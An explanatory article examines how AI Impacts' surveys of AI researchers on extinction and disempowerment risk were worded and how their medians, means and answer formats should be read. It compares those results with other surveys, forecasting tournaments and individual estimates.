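The 2023 answers are the latest that AI Impacts has published on extinction. They come from four questions, because that year the team added the 100-year question, which repeats the general extinction question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. Everyone got the overall-impact question, and chance decided which of the other three each person also saw. Grace and colleagues report these results:

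| Question | Event | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | The same outcomes, from human inability to control AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
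| 100-year | The same outcomes from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

None of the four questions covers extinction alone. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team added disempowerment to the three direct questions to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. A researcher who thinks extinction is almost impossible but sees a 10% chance that machines will permanently take control of the world should therefore answer 10%.

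Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. Some people don't regard disempowerment as a disaster. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, one participant put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

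The overall-impact question is broader still, because even a permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues note that answers to it were close to those on the direct extinction questions, which might mean that most respondents had extinction or something comparable in mind.

The medians are close, but the means differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the general extinction question with an audience at Harvard, gives the survey means as 9% on the overall-impact question and 16.2% on the general extinction question. One would expect the overall-impact mean to be higher, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and assuming that HLMI will exist should make an AI disaster more likely. Different samples can't explain much of the gap, because the people who answered the general extinction question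 also got the overall-impact question.

Respondents may have had consistent views that explain part of the gap, since AI weaker than HLMI could help someone cause extinction, and some respondents may not count disempowerment as extremely bad. The format of the questions probably explains more of it. On the overall-impact question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to the worst one meant giving less to the other four. On the direct questions, they considered a single catastrophe by itself, and people tend to give an event a higher probability when they don't have to weigh it against named alternatives.

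### Assuming HLMI, with no deadline

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, objected to questions that assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He told Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes such machines for granted, and that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist changes what an answer means. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. That researcher sees a 5% chance of HLMI turning out extremely badly, so a headline that reports the 10% without the assumption doubles the estimate. But the assumption doesn't explain why researchers gave such high numbers, because in 2023 the three questions without it drew higher answers than the one with it.

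Until 2023 none of the questions had a time limit, so extinction in the year 3000 counted as much as extinction in 2040. The mean answer to the 100-year question was 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, quotes this figure without mentioning disempowerment. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was six points lower than on the general extinction question, slightly more than sampling error would explain. This modest difference suggests that most of the risk respondents saw falls within a century. It is unknown how much of it falls within the next ten or twenty years, the period a newspaper reader may have in mind.

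The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven also complained to Scientific American that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the AI would be able to do. Only the loss-of-control question includes a cause, and that cause is very general.

### Why the narrower question had the higher median

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the question about extinction from loss of control and 5% for the question about extinction from AI advances in general. The loss-of-control median should have been the lower of the two, because loss of control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction.

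In 2023, the median answer was 5% on the general extinction question and 10% on the loss-of-control question, though the shares of people answering 10% or more differed by only four percentage points. Such a small difference can double the median because answers cluster at round numbers. On the general question, about 621 of 1,321 people answered 10% or more. The median is the 661st answer, so it would have been 10% if about 40 more people had answered 10% instead of 5%. On the loss-of-control question, about 337 of 661 people answered 10% or more. The median there is the 331st answer, so it would have fallen below 10% if seven of those people had answered 5%.

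Chance could explain a four-point gap between two random groups, since the 95% margin is nearly five points. But chance is a less convincing explanation because the medians were in the same order two years in a row, and consistent answers should differ in the opposite direction.

The wording may also have helped raise the estimates. Naming a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine, and psychologists have found that people sometimes rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a more general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the question, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. They could have taken the inability as given and estimated only how likely it would be to end in extinction, which would produce a higher number.

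The published results don't show which explanation is right. Whichever it is, the 10% median that Harris used and the 5% median in later headlines are not evidence of different levels of concern.

### Percentages and odds

All four questions asked for percentages, so their similar medians are no evidence that the answers would stay the same in another format. One experiment suggests they might not. It was part of a project on threats to humanity that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The team's 2023 report on the project also gave results from a survey of 912 college graduates. When answering in percentages, the median graduate gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

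In a follow-up, the team showed graduates ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become president of the United States. It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier answer of 2%, or 1 in 50.

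If AI researchers reacted the same way, the popular claim would reflect the answer format more than their beliefs. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect is possible, but expect technical training to weaken it.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that "5%" stands for a tiny number. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they had all meant something minuscule. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and entered a larger one, but they are weaker against the possibility that respondents had no number in mind until the format suggested a range. The graduates' 2% isn't a natural rounding of 1 in 30 million either.

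Grace also points out that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that the answers in odds may be no more accurate than the percentages. That is fair, because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and a list of very rare events could easily lower people's answers. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the others. They had probably come across other small risks, so their estimates should have been lower if such examples reliably made people give lower numbers.

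The survey gives some evidence that the format of a question affects AI researchers' answers. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years. When it gave people fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities, their combined answers implied 34 years. The researchers also gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave "full automation of labor", which is nearly the same thing, a 50% chance by 2116. These inconsistencies are large, but far smaller than a factor of 600,000. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers for the odds of extinction the way the team asked the graduates.

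More broadly, Dietterich told Scientific American that most respondents are probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". This is almost certainly right, since respondents spent about 16 minutes on the whole 2023 survey and didn't have to justify their estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge to draw on.

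Grace agrees that the answers are rough estimates but sees two uses for them. They refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and governments can use them because they have to act on somebody's guesses. The first use is valid even if every number is a hunch, because it depends only on what researchers believe.

### Other surveys and forecasts

The closest comparison to AI Impacts' surveys is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes as the overall-impact question. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Part of the difference may again come from which round number the middle person chose.

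Other surveys differ more in what they asked or whom they asked. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Karger and colleagues' tournament that year brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed with statements about risk, but did not ask for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Responsible AI UK reports the answers. The February 2026 survey covered people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to human survival.

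| Date | Group | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 524 | Median 2% |
| 2022 | Language-processing researchers | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 327 | 36% agreed |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 88 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Part of a group of 59 specialists | Median 3% |
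| 2024 | AI researchers in over 90 countries | What worries you most about AI? | 3,718 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Published January 2025 | AI experts, mostly academics | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 111 | 77% agreed |
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 59 | Median 25% |

The tournament shows most clearly that estimates depend on who is asked, because everyone answered the same question. The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. The median among 15 specialists in existential risk was higher still, at 4.75%. The groups had four months to debate and an incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's views much.

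The AI experts' median of 3% is not far from AI Impacts' 5%, even though it covers only extinction and has an earlier deadline. But because there were so few experts, the 95% interval around their median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

Who answered also had a large effect on the summit's 25%, since people who work on preventing a catastrophe have usually concluded that it is a serious possibility. But the question wasn't limited to AI, and one participant expected most of the danger to come through the collapse of civilisation and nuclear war. The Harvard audience's mean before the event, on an adapted version of the general extinction question, was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the higher mean mainly to the audience having chosen to attend, along with changes in the wording and more than two years of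 progress in AI.

One way to choose between the groups is to compare how well they have predicted so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of the chance of extinction.

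Newer panels mostly don't estimate the probability of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the institute's current panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security practitioners, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached their limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each respondent set their own limit, so the result can't be converted into a probability.

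### Why 3% and 48% can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their main worry, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of an outcome. Answers about a main worry spread over dozens of topics, so each topic gets a small share. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers, and privacy in 4.0%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, with separate categories for the related worries of alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%).

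Answers about misinformation differed greatly with the type of question. In the open question, 8.8% of researchers named it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern the spread of false information deserved, and 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme". The 8.8% clearly doesn't mean that researchers don't care about misinformation, so the 3.4% for extinction is poor evidence that they dismiss that risk, though it is good evidence that extinction is seldom the first thing on their minds.

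Both surveys also found that most researchers were optimistic about AI on balance. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers in the O'Donovan survey saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

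The same person can give answers that look contradictory. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

### Personal estimates

Estimates from well-known individuals are personal judgments, not survey results. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk gives the date as "by 2030", but a decade from 2026 ends in 2036. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction and has no date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, and warns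 that people mean different things by "doom".

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no numerical estimate that month. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios, he also wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. Most people dying is not the same as extinction, and the warning is conditional on someone building superintelligence.
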